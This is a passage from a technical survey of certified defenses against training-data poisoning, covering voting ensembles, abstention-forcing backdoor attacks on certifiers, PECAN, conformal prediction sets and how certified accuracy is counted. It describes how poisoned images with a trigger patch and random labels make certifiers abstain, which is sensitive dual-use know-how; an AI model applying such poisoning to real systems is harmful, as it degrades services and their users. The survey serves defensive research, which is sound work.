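Partition aggregation never has to abstain, because the defender can count all the votes exactly. Bagging only estimates the vote shares, by default from 1,000 base models. Jia and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to decide whether the leading class would also lead in the ideal ensemble, with a base model for every possible subsample.

The system computes a lower confidence limit for the leading class's share of the vote and an upper limit for the runner-up's. If the lower limit is above the upper one, it returns the label and calculates how many poisons it can tolerate. Otherwise, it abstains. It always abstains on a tie, but it also abstains on many votes with a clear winner.

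The required lead is large because the 0.1% error allowance must cover the whole test set. Jia and colleagues divide it among 10,000 test images and then among the ten classes, so each limit may have at most a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. If two classes share all 1,000 votes, a rough calculation from these settings gives about 590 votes as the minimum for the winner. At 560 to 440, the system would abstain despite the winner's 120-vote lead. If the same 0.1% covered only one test image, about 560 votes would be enough.

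Training more base models makes the estimates more precise. With 4,000, the winner would need only about 54.5% of the vote instead of 59%. An abstention can therefore result from training too few base models, even when the classes aren't nearly tied in the ideal ensemble.

An attacker can exploit this uncertainty without bringing the two classes level. In an ensemble of 1,000, reducing the winner's share from 62% to 57% is enough to make the test fail. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because Jia and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the ideal ensemble would return the same label after poisoning, for inputs on which the system did not abstain. When the attack is close to the certified limit, the winner's lead in the ideal ensemble may be so small that the test can't detect it with a newly trained ensemble of 1,000.

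Levine and Feizi argue that avoiding this estimation has only a small downside. They compare the two approaches for 200 label flips on a dataset the size of MNIST, with 50 labels per base model. The flips can reach at most 16.7% of the base models in a fixed partition, compared with 15.4% in an ideal random ensemble. The fixed partition therefore needs a slightly larger lead for the same certificate, but no extra margin for sampling error.

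Wang and colleagues raise another problem for systems that stay in use. Jia and colleagues' error limit applies to a test set of fixed size, while an online service keeps receiving new inputs. If the service uses the same test throughout, the chance of at least one false certificate grows with each input. The service could make the test stricter as inputs accumulate, but it would then refuse more often. The increase would be slow, since a million inputs would raise the required share only from about 59% to 60%.

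Whether an evaluation should allow abstentions depends on what it is measuring. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses classifiers with a similar statistical test to protect private information, records every abstention when it reports certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. But when it measures how well the method resists privacy attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise, an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained, and the results would overstate the method's protection. The same applies to poisoning experiments that count only wrong labels as successful attacks.

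## Attacks that aim at abstention, and guarantees that count it as failure

An attacker who forces an abstention sends the decision to the fallback, which may be all the attacker wants if the fallback is slower, more expensive or less accurate than the model. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) gives the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends unclear cases to human reviewers. An attacker who can make the scanner abstain on any app containing a certain piece of code, and who gets that code into a popular library, overwhelms the reviewers and prevents ordinary updates from being released.

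Security engineers separate integrity (the system's decisions are right) from availability (it makes them in time and at an acceptable cost). A fallback usually gives up one of the two, and its type determines which.

Human review mainly costs availability. A model classifies an input in milliseconds and a person needs at least seconds, so Lorenz and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of 1,000. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input is

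c(model) + a · c(fallback).

The second term dominates unless abstentions are very rare, so doubling the abstention rate nearly doubles the total cost. A slower but more precise certifier has the same drawback. Integrity holds only while reviewers have time to do their job properly.

If a second, uncertified model answers whenever the main model abstains, the attack reduces integrity instead of availability. Suppose the main model is right on 95% of the inputs it answers and the second model is right on 60%. The system is then right 93% of the time when the main model abstains on 5% of inputs, and 78% of the time when it abstains on half. This calculation treats both accuracies as fixed, but the second model might do better on inputs that an attacker has pushed into abstention, since many of them would be easier than the ones the main model normally refuses.

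Poisoning creates a more serious problem for this fallback, because an attacker who poisons the ensemble may also have poisoned the second model if it learned from the same training data. As the vote-gap calculations showed, forcing an abstention often takes fewer poisons than forcing a wrong label. A few mislabelled copies of the target might be enough to make the ensemble abstain and also make the second model misclassify it. The system would then return the wrong label with only as many poisons as an abstention requires, although the ensemble's guarantee would still hold.

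A default action doesn't depend on the input, so nobody can poison it, but the attacker may want that action. If a spam filter delivers every message it can't classify, a spammer who forces an abstention gets the spam delivered, which is a loss of integrity. If the filter quarantines those messages, the spammer gains nothing, but a competitor can force abstentions on a company's invoices to have them held back, which is a loss of availability. Availability also suffers when an authentication system refuses access by default or a self-driving car stops by default.

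### Poisoning a model so that its certifier fails

Lorenz and colleagues carried out such an attack on neural networks with certifiers. These certifiers prove that changing each pixel of a test input by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't change the predicted label. Unlike a poisoning certificate, this guarantee doesn't cover changes to the training data. The experiment shows how poisoning can send inputs to the fallback, but it doesn't measure how many poisons this would take against a voting ensemble.

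The certifiers compute a lower and an upper bound on each class's score over all permitted changes to the input. The proof succeeds if the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. Otherwise the system abstains. An attacker who can bring the scores close together will therefore make the proof fail, whichever class scores highest.

The paper considers two attackers. One controls the training process, like a supplier who sells a finished model. The other can only add examples to the training set. Both can later put a trigger, a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner, on the inputs they want refused.

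The attacker who only adds data puts the square on ordinary images and gives them random labels. The model can't learn a consistent label for these images, so its predictions become uncertain on any image with the square. In the main experiments, the added images amounted to 1% of the training set, or about 600 images on MNIST.

The table shows how often the system then abstained, calculated as 100% minus the share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust. Adversarial training trains the model on images altered to mislead it, and provable training directly rewards the model for giving the certifier wide margins.

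| Dataset | Training | ε | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.02 | 11.7% | 13.4% | 84.4% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.02 | 7.7% | 8.5% | 84.3% |
| MNIST | Provable | 0.02 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| MNIST | Provable | 0.05 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 0.005 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 86.9% |
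| GTSRB | Adversarial | 0.005 | 36.9% | 43.6% | 82.5% |
| GTSRB | Provable | 0.005 | 17.0% | 17.8% | 59.2% |

On MNIST, a developer who tested the poisoned model on images without the trigger would see almost nothing wrong. On the traffic signs, abstentions on such images rose by up to eight points (from 53.3% to 61.6% with ordinary training), which a careful developer might notice.

The MNIST model was a small fully connected network, and the traffic-sign model was a small convolutional network. Lorenz and colleagues used the certifier auto_LiRPA for the main results and repeated the MNIST test at ε = 0.02 with a second certifier, DeepPoly, which gave nearly identical rates. At ε = 0.003, a larger poisoned network with six convolutional layers abstained on 68% of triggered traffic signs, compared with 50% of ordinary ones. The effect is smaller on this network partly because the certifier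 works poorly on larger networks even without an attack.

The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), reports that 1% poisoned data can force the fallback on up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. In the earlier version's MNIST results, poisoning reached 100% only for ε of 0.04 or more with ordinary or adversarial training, and in those settings the clean model already abstained on 66% to 96% of triggered images. The earlier version's headline figure, a drop of 95 percentage points in certified predictions, comes from the attacker who controls training, not the one who adds data.

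Lorenz and colleagues also report two different abstention rates for what they describe as the same experiment, with 1% poison and the ordinary MNIST model, and don't explain the difference. The rate is 84.4% in their main results but 96.5% in the experiment that varied the amount of poison, where even 0.5% poison gave 91.1%. The attack is clearly effective on any of these figures, but the exact rates shouldn't be relied on much.

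The models with provable training got only 8.8% of triggered digits right on average, so the row for ε = 0.05 doesn't show a successful defense, even though the poisoned model hardly abstained more often than the clean one. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training pushes the model towards wide margins even when the labels are meaningless, so that it picks an arbitrary label and sticks to it. The certifier then correctly proves that small changes to the image wouldn't alter the wrong answer, and for most purposes a certified wrong answer is worse than an abstention.

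They also tried three existing defenses against backdoors:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the rest a little more. With three quarters of the neurons in one layer removed, the ordinary MNIST model still abstained on 62% of triggered images, compared with 9% of clean ones.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that turns every image into one particular class. It found nothing, because this trigger doesn't favour any class.
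- Trojan network detection looks for an unusually large change in the model's class scores. It failed for much the same reason, since the scores of all classes changed by similar amounts.

Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to be possible with other certifiers, but they didn't test any based on voting. In a voting ensemble of 1,200 base models on MNIST, 600 poisoned images would leave at least half the models with none, and the others could hardly learn what the square means from one or two examples. With 16 base models, each would get about 37 poisoned images. Each model might then learn a different arbitrary label for triggered digits, which would split the vote and cause an abstention. This is a guess, but Wang and Feizi's backdoor experiments give it some support, since their attacks weakened when each part received only a few triggered images.

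An attacker who can submit inputs may not need to poison the training data to cause abstentions. Every system that requires a minimum radius abstains on some inputs even without an attack, and an attacker who finds a few can submit them, or close variants, repeatedly. Poisoning matters when the attacker wants the system to abstain on other people's inputs, or on inputs it would normally answer.

### Letting base models abstain inside the vote

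Certificates for plain partition aggregation don't cover a test input that carries a trigger. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) covers such inputs by combining the vote with the kind of certifier that Lorenz and colleagues attacked. As before, the defender trains base models on disjoint parts of the data. For each test input, a certifier then checks every base model separately. A base model abstains if the certifier can't prove that the model's prediction would stay the same under every trigger up to a stated size.

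Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning class, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of base models that abstain. The certified radius is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up has the smaller class index and 0 otherwise. Abstaining base models count as if they had all voted for the runner-up, because the attacker's trigger might make them do so.

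In the earlier example, 24 base models voted for class 3, 17 for class 5 and 9 for class 1, which gave a radius of 3. If the check fails for two of the 24, one of the 17 and one of the 9, then N₁ is 22, N₂ is 16 and N₃ is 4, so the radius is (22 − 16 − 4) / 2 = 1. When a base model abstains instead of voting for the winner, the gap shrinks as much as it would from a poison.

A radius of r guarantees that the ensemble returns the same label as it would have with clean training data and a clean input, as long as the attacker has made at most r insertions or deletions and the trigger is within the stated size. A radius of 0 covers triggers but no poison. If the number in the formula is negative before halving, there is no certificate. As under the threshold rule for plain voting, the whole system abstains when the radius is below the budget it has to withstand.

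Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on images and on EMBER, a malware detection dataset. In the image tests, the attacker added patches to 0.2% of the training images without changing their labels. One of these tests used only two CIFAR-10 classes. For EMBER, the attacker altered 0.1% of the training examples so that malware with three altered features would pass as harmless. An attack counted as a success only if the system mislabeled an input that it would have classified correctly without the trigger.

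| Test | Defense | Attack success | Correct, with trigger | Abstained, with trigger | Abstained, clean test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | None | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Plain voting | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 23.45% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 23.95% |
| MNIST | None | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | – |
| MNIST | PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 20.31% |
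| EMBER | None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | – |
| EMBER | Plain voting | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 5.20% |
| EMBER | PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 56.42% |

(PECAN's three figures for triggered CIFAR-10 images add up to 101%, so one of them is probably slightly wrong.)

PECAN almost eliminates wrong labels, but on two of the three tests it does so largely by abstaining. On CIFAR-10, it abstained on about three quarters of the triggered images and a quarter of the clean ones. The trigger may not account for the whole difference, because the two test sets may contain different mixes of classes. Still, an attacker who only wanted abstentions could get them from a backdoor designed for another purpose. On MNIST, the trigger caused no extra abstentions.

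On EMBER, PECAN abstained on more than half of the clean programs. At that rate, a service that receives 200,000 programs, both harmless and malicious, would send about 113,000 of them to the fallback even without an attack.

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also measured a weak fallback, which is rarely done. They ran PECAN on EMBER without letting it abstain, so that it returned the ensemble's label even when certification failed. Attack success rose from 2.19% to 25.47%, and accuracy on triggered malware rose from 29.46% to 74.53%. PECAN had abstained on 68% of the triggered malware. Without abstention, it labeled 45 percentage points of that correctly and 23 incorrectly, so trusting the uncertified vote let through about a third of the malware it had refused to classify.

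PECAN's certificate also doesn't show how often an attacker could make the system abstain. A trigger of the permitted size moves the input up to that distance from the clean one, and the certifier then checks all inputs up to the same distance from the triggered one. To be sure of keeping its vote, a base model's prediction must be stable for changes twice as large as the trigger, for much the same reason that the clean radius must be 2b if the system is to keep answering after b poisons. A defender who wants a guaranteed answer would have to meet both requirements at once.

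The check can also be slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that PECAN would need 42 minutes to certify a single TinyImageNet image for 100 ResNets with one of the more precise certifiers. They acknowledge that attackers might try to make PECAN abstain, and recommend fallback mechanisms or human review.

### Learners that get no credit for refusing

A system that always abstains never gives a wrong label, so a guarantee against wrong labels isn't enough to make a system useful. The learner from Balcan and colleagues, described in the previous section, guarantees each label up to a level η of altered training data. It could meet this guarantee trivially by always returning a negative level, which guarantees nothing. Balcan and colleagues therefore measure a learner by the inputs on which an attacker can't make it abstain.

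Suppose an attacker can alter at most a share η of a clean training set S. An input x belongs to the η-robustly-reliable region if, on every training set the attacker could produce, the learner returns a label for x with a level of at least η. A single poisoned set on which the learner returns a lower level excludes x, even if the label is right. The learner's score is the share of all inputs in this region, so a forced refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer would.

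For voting ensembles, the closest equivalent is the share of inputs classified correctly with a clean radius of at least 2b. However, Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels everything negative has an unlimited certified radius, because the training data doesn't affect it. In their framework, that classifier can't have a positive level unless it is the only rule under consideration.

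The size of the region depends on the class of rules that the defender assumes the true labels follow. For flat boundaries and inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the region contains at least a share

1 − π√d · (2η + ε)

of all inputs, where ε is an allowance for having a finite amount of data. With 1% poison and ε = 0.1%, this gives the earlier figure of 80% in nine dimensions, but only 34% in a hundred, and nothing from about 230 onwards. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The formula is only a lower limit, so the true region could be larger, but it shows how quickly the provable part can disappear.

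Computing the region can also be hard. The general method requires finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which no one can do efficiently for every class. For flat boundaries, Balcan and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in reasonable time for a broad family of data distributions. The algorithm applies to an attacker who can in effect add examples but can't choose which clean ones to replace.

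Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, note that the learner must abstain on x whenever two rules in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about x. A large neural network can usually fit its training set while giving an unseen image any label. If the class contains every function such a network can represent, the learner must abstain on nearly every new image, even without an attacker. Blum and Saless propose a regularized version of the guarantee that can still be useful for such flexible classes.

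### Answers that become too vague to use

Some systems return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A set such as "pneumonia or bronchitis" is less informative to a doctor than a single diagnosis but more useful than an abstention. Poisoning can enlarge these sets until they include almost every label, which makes them nearly as unhelpful to the user as an abstention.

Conformal prediction is the standard way to build such sets. The defender trains a classifier and chooses a score for how well each label fits an input, such as the classifier's probability for that label. They then compute the scores of the true labels on a separate calibration set and pick a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, the system returns every label whose score reaches the threshold.

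If calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, the set contains the true label with at least 90% probability, or another percentage the defender chooses. This property is called coverage. Like the older accuracy guarantees against poisoning, it's an average over inputs and doesn't protect any particular input.

Coverage doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets. A system that always returns all ten CIFAR-10 labels has perfect coverage but is useless. An attacker can enlarge a real system's sets by adding calibration images with wrong labels. The classifier gives those labels low scores, so the threshold falls and more labels qualify.

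Poisoning the training data has a similar effect. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, explain that it can't break average coverage as long as calibration and test examples remain interchangeable, because the calibration step comes after training and adapts to a bad classifier. But it adapts partly by making the sets larger. (An attacker who knows the calibration images could make the classifier behave differently on them than on new ones, and coverage might then fail too.)

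Scholten and Günnemann therefore certify each set separately. A set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. Size reliability protects against an attacker who wants vague answers. The attacker has separate budgets for the training data and the calibration data. Flipping a label counts as one change, while altering the image still counts as two.

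The method partitions both the training data and the calibration data. The defender trains base models on separate parts of the training data and scores each label based on its share of their votes. The defender then computes a threshold from each part of the calibration data and gets one set of labels per part. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

The number of sets in which a label must appear explains much of the result. With 22 calibration parts and 90% coverage, the rule requires a label to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. (If the sets were independent, the true label would meet this threshold about 94% of the time, and raising the threshold to 19 would reduce that to 83%.) Changing one calibration example affects only one set, so an attacker must change at least five examples to remove a label that appears in all 22 sets, and at least 18 to add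 a label that appears in none. The high threshold therefore protects much better against adding labels to small sets than against removing labels.

The measured guarantees on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. With four poisoned calibration examples out of 1,000, more than 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable, and with 15, more than 87% were size reliable. The sets contained 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6% of them must have been empty. An empty set is effectively an abstention, but it counts as coverage reliable under the definition because it has no label to remove.

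Training data is harder to protect because one poisoned example can change a base model's vote on the test image and on every calibration image, which lets the attacker move the scores and the threshold together. With 100 base models, the average set grew to 3.18 labels before any attack. With four poisoned training examples, just over 34% of the sets were coverage reliable, and the guarantee on size was weaker. When the attacker could change three training and three calibration examples, the method used 40 calibration parts and guaranteed coverage reliability for just over 31% of the sets.

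In the training case, the defense itself causes some of the vagueness it is meant to prevent. When a set contains three of ten labels, whoever makes the final decision still has to do most of the work of choosing one. Scholten and Günnemann say practitioners have to balance set size against reliability for their own application.

A set that could grow from one label to two also fails the size certificate's test, just as one that could grow to ten does. A human reviewer might find two labels a minor nuisance but ten useless, so a certified upper limit on the set's size under attack would be more useful for planning than a yes or no.

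An attacker who can delete calibration data can also leave a part with too few examples for the defender to compute a valid threshold. For 90% coverage, each part needs at least nine. The certificate therefore requires even the smallest part to have nine examples left after the attacker has used the whole budget on it. Spreading 1,000 examples over 40 parts gives 25 each on average, which leaves room for a few deletions but not for many more parts.

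### When abstaining is safe

Abstaining prevents a model from giving a wrong answer, but whether it is safe for the user depends on what happens after the model abstains.

Suppose the app store gets 10,000 submissions a day, its scanner abstains on 5% of them, and its reviewers can handle 800. They normally get 500 cases a day. Then an attacker gets a trigger into a library that 10% of the apps use, and the scanner abstains on all of those apps. The reviewers now get 1,450 cases a day. After a week they are 4,550 cases behind, nearly six days of work, even though the scanner has not mislabelled any apps.

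At this point the store must either delay honest developers or approve apps with little or no review. If it approves them, the attacker can submit actual malware while the reviewers are overwhelmed. The attack on availability then becomes an attack on integrity, and the scanner's certificates don't help because approval no longer depends on the scanner.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not only the occasional difficult case. This is a demanding standard. A store would need enough reviewers for every submission, so the scanner would only save them work. A self-driving car would need a driver ready to take over at every traffic sign.

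Lorenz and colleagues call for proven limits on how often an attacker can force an abstention. Such limits would allow a smaller fallback. Plain voting already gives a defender a partial guarantee. In the earlier calculation for 50 base models on CIFAR-10 with b = 5, at least 46.44% of images were certain to get an answer. Planning for refusals on all the others would be safe but probably excessive, since an attacker may not be able to force them all with one poisoned training set.

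## Whether certified accuracy is the right summary

Papers on poisoning certificates usually summarize a defense with a single figure, certified accuracy, but they use the name for two different quantities. A defender who confuses the two can overestimate how well individual inputs are protected.

Levine and Feizi use "certified accuracy" to mean the certified fraction. They note that attacks on different inputs may need different poisons, so this measure lets the attacker use the full budget separately on each input. Wang and colleagues call this measure the certified fraction and reserve "certified accuracy" for a lower bound on the accuracy that remains when the attacker must choose one poisoned training set and the resulting model classifies the whole test set.

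Write c(x, D) = 1 if the ensemble trained on D classifies x correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Let D range over all training sets within the budget. With n test inputs, an attacker who can start again for every input leaves an accuracy of

(1/n) · Σₓ min over D of c(x, D),

whereas an attacker who has to use one poisoned set for all of them leaves

min over D of (1/n) · Σₓ c(x, D).

The lower expression is the worst-case accuracy under a single poisoned training set. It is at least as large as the upper expression, because no training set harms the prediction on an input more than the set designed for that input. The certified fraction is a provable lower bound on the upper expression, and therefore on both.

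Researchers still haven't settled on one meaning of "certified accuracy". Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use it for worst-case accuracy in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, while *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses it in Levine and Feizi's sense.

### Three inputs and five base models

Suppose five base models vote on two classes. The ensemble classifies three inputs correctly, each by three votes to two.

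| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on input A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Vote on input B | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Vote on input C | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Predictions that change if the attacker controls this model | A, C | A, C | A, B | B, C | B |

Every input has a vote gap of 1 and a radius of 0, so the certified fraction at a budget of 1 is zero. But one poison reaches only one base model, and no model voted with the majority on all three inputs, so the attacker can change at most two predictions and the worst-case accuracy is one third. With two poisons, an attacker who controls models 1 and 3 can change all three predictions, which reduces the worst-case accuracy to zero.

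With two classes and an odd number of base models, the two figures can't differ by much at a budget of 1. On each input with a gap of 1, more than half of the models vote for the winner. The average model therefore votes for the winner on more than half of these inputs, and at least one model must match or exceed that average. A single poison in that model's part of the training data could change the predictions on more than half of these inputs.

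The argument fails with ten classes, where the winner may have far fewer than half the votes, but Wang and colleagues still measured similar proportions. For each part of the training data, they assumed that the attacker controls it and counted the correct predictions certain to survive. They then took the lowest count. The table gives their results for plain partition aggregation at a budget of 1. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct but uncertified inputs that one poisoned set might change.

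| Dataset | Base models | Accuracy without attack | Certified fraction | Worst-case accuracy | Share that one set might change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.84% | 54.82% | 55.19% | 64% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.80% | 87.61% | 87.99% | 68% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.56% | 53.26% | 53.96% | 70% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.75% | 95.71% | 95.71% | 100% |

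(On MNIST, the last column concerns only four digits.)

On CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, the difference between worst-case accuracy and the certified fraction is 0.94 percentage points. This is close to the 1.07-point gain in certified fraction from Finite Aggregation with d = 32 at the same budget. Anyone who compared one defense's worst-case accuracy with another's certified fraction could therefore mistake a difference in counting for a better defense.

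Wang and colleagues report these figures only for a budget of 1 and describe their method as computationally inefficient. With 50 parts, the number of cases to check rises from 50 at a budget of 1 to about 10 billion at a budget of 10.

### The collective certificate

Chen and colleagues turn the search for the most damaging poisoned set into an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Their certificate covers bagging in the broad sense of any ensemble whose base models train on subsets of the data and vote. Partition aggregation is the special case in which the subsets don't overlap.

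For partition aggregation, the program has one variable per base model, which is 1 if the attacker changes that model's training data and 0 otherwise. With a budget of r insertions or deletions, at most r variables can be 1. Let A be the set of attacked models, and let a(c) be the number of them that originally voted for class c on a given input. In the worst case, all attacked models that supported the winner c desert it, and all those that didn't already support a rival c′ move to it. The prediction changes if, for some rival,

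V(c) − a(c) < V(c′) + |A| − a(c′) + ½ · t(c′),

where V(c) is again the number of votes for c, |A| is the number of attacked models, and t(c′) is 1 if the rival wins ties against c. The ½ decides ties without affecting any other case. The program looks for the set A that changes the most predictions. To get the worst-case accuracy, the defender runs it only on the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly, subtracts the maximum from their number, and divides by the size of the test set.

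In the example with five models, the program would compare five possible attacks and find a maximum of two changed predictions.

Ordinary bagging is harder to certify because one training example can be in many random subsets. The program needs a variable for every training example, and an attacker can pick the examples that reach the most base models. If a few of these examples together reach more than half of the models, no prediction has a guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, Chen and colleagues could certify nothing for ordinary bagging at a budget of 5. They therefore propose hash bagging, which assigns examples to subsets by hash functions, so that an insertion or deletion reaches at most one base model per hash function. Hash bagging also shrinks the program from 50,000 variables to 50.

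The result is exact as long as the proof may use only the votes and must assume that the attacker fully controls every base model they reach. But it can take very long to compute. Chen and colleagues say that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They infer this from being able to write the problem as an integer program, but that shows only that it is no harder than integer programming in general. Their conclusion is probably still right, because choosing a few models that break as many majorities as possible closely resembles the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

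To save time, Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups, find the most damaging attack on each group separately, and add up the changed predictions. This gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because using a different poisoned set for each group can only help the attacker. This collective bound is loosest with one input per group, where it equals the certified fraction, and it equals the worst-case accuracy when a single group contains the whole test set.

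Small groups can miss the effect. In the three-input example, one poison can change any two of the predictions, so splitting the inputs into a pair and a single input still gives a bound of zero. Larger groups give better bounds if the solver can finish. With a limit of two seconds per test input, the bound improved as the groups grew, then got worse when the solver ran out of time and returned loose estimates.

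The table shows the gains for ensembles with disjoint subsets. Each test set has 10,000 inputs. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, while Electricity and Bank are two-class tabular tasks. The image results use groups, so the true worst-case accuracy may be higher than the table shows.

| Dataset | Base models | Budget | Certified fraction | Collective bound on accuracy | Reduction in possible damage |
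| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% | 17.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 86.35% | 87.16% | 24.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% | 19.3% |
| Electricity | 20 | 2 | 76.21% | 76.63% | 35.6% |
| Electricity | 20 | 4 | 74.62% | 75.47% | 30.7% |
| Bank | 20 | 2 | 74.03% | 74.64% | 9.9% |
| Bank | 20 | 4 | 46.44% | 46.85% | 1.2% |

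The last column compares how many correct predictions the attacker might change under the two ways of counting. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10, the collective count adds 4.08 points without changing the classifier. Finite Aggregation gained 3.87 points in certified fraction at the same budget but needed 32 times as many base models.

The relative reduction shrinks as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks rises steeply, so one of them is more likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions together. On the Bank data with a budget of 4, a single poisoned set could change nearly every correct prediction that lacks a certificate, so the certified fraction is almost the same as the worst-case accuracy.

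Other classifiers gain more from certifying inputs jointly. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues study a classifier that labels an input by a vote among all training examples within a fixed distance of it. They certify groups of inputs whose predicted labels all differ. Each training example has only one label, so deleting it takes a vote away from the predicted label of at most one input in the group, and the attacker has to divide their deletions among the inputs.

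Suppose two such inputs each have a vote gap of 5, the rivals win ties, and the attacker can alter three examples by deleting three and inserting three. The insertions can raise both rivals by three votes, which leaves a gap of 2 on each input. Closing that gap takes two deletions for either input but four for both. The attacker has only three, so at least one of the two predictions must survive, even though neither input has a certificate on its own.

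On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, this joint certification improved certified accuracy by 15.1%. It doesn't work for the more common k-nearest-neighbour classifier, where the number of voters is fixed and deleting one neighbour brings in another.

For voting ensembles, the collective bound may also be much too pessimistic about real attacks. It assumes that one inserted example can make a base model wrong on every test input where its vote matters. This is plausible for a single known target, since the attacker can insert a mislabelled copy of it. It's much less plausible that one image among 1,000 could control a base model's votes on thousands of different photographs. An attacker who wants broad damage would probably need many more poisons than the bound assumes.

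### Which figure fits which attacker

| What the attacker wants | Figure that describes the risk |
| --- | --- |
| As many errors as possible | Worst-case accuracy |
| An error on one input, fixed in advance | Certified fraction |
| An error on any input from a known list | Smallest radius on the list |
| An error on any input of a certain kind | Certified fraction within that group |
| Errors on most of a group at once | Worst-case accuracy within that group |
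| Abstentions | Share of inputs with a guaranteed answer |

Chen and colleagues consider worst-case accuracy the more practical measure, because a poisoned training set affects all predictions and most attack papers try to maximize a success rate over many targets. But an attacker who can affect every prediction may care about only one. A success rate over many targets can also be an average of separate attacks. When Xu and colleagues tested how easily images could be poisoned, they built a new poisoned set for each target and averaged the results, which corresponds to the certified fraction. Suya and colleagues study attacks on overall accuracy, yet they write that attacks on a particular input or a defined subset better capture many realistic goals.

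For a single target, worst-case accuracy is too optimistic. In the three-input example it is one third, although an attacker with one poison can change any one of the three predictions. A bank customer targeted by the attacker is no safer because the attacker couldn't have changed another customer's decision at the same time. If the target resembles a randomly drawn test input, the certified fraction gives the right probability that it is protected.

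Neither figure is much use against an attacker who looks for the weakest input, since such an attacker needs only one uncertified input. If the defender can list the inputs that matter, the relevant number is the smallest radius on the list. If that radius is 12, no attack with 12 or fewer insertions or deletions can change any prediction on the list. Increasing the radii of the other inputs doesn't strengthen this guarantee.

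Often the defender can't list the inputs in advance, as with phishing emails that haven't been written yet. They can instead measure the certified fraction on a sample of similar inputs, but a small sample gives only a loose bound. Even if all 40 sampled members of a group have a certificate, up to about 7% of the group could still lack one, at the 95% confidence level.

If an attacker wants to change predictions across a whole group, the defender can run Chen and colleagues' program on that group alone. This is easier than computing the worst-case accuracy for the full test set, because the program is smaller.

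### Why the certified fraction is still worth publishing

The certified fraction on a public test set lets researchers compare defenses. Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues all tested their voting methods on CIFAR-10, so readers can compare the results directly. Two companies' lists of protected inputs would have nothing in common, so the smallest certified radius on one company's list would be of little use in judging the other's classifier.

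The smallest radius over a whole public test set wouldn't work as a substitute for the certified fraction. Misclassified inputs count as −1, so every classifier that makes at least one mistake would score −1. One unusual image can also determine the minimum, whereas a certified fraction of 46% on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about one percentage point in either direction.

A protected list also depends on the defender guessing what the attacker wants. A hospital might list its laboratory alerts when the attacker is interested in its invoices. The certified fraction treats all test inputs alike, so it includes targets that nobody thought of, provided the test set contains inputs like them.

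The certified fraction is useful against broad attacks too, since it is a valid lower bound on worst-case accuracy at every budget. The defender can compute it by counting the votes on each input once, without solving an integer program. A company that needs to show that accuracy stays above 80% under attack doesn't need the integer program if the certified fraction is 82%.

These are good reasons to publish certified accuracy, preferably as a curve over many budgets, but not to rely on it alone when deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to deploy.

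### Two kinds of median

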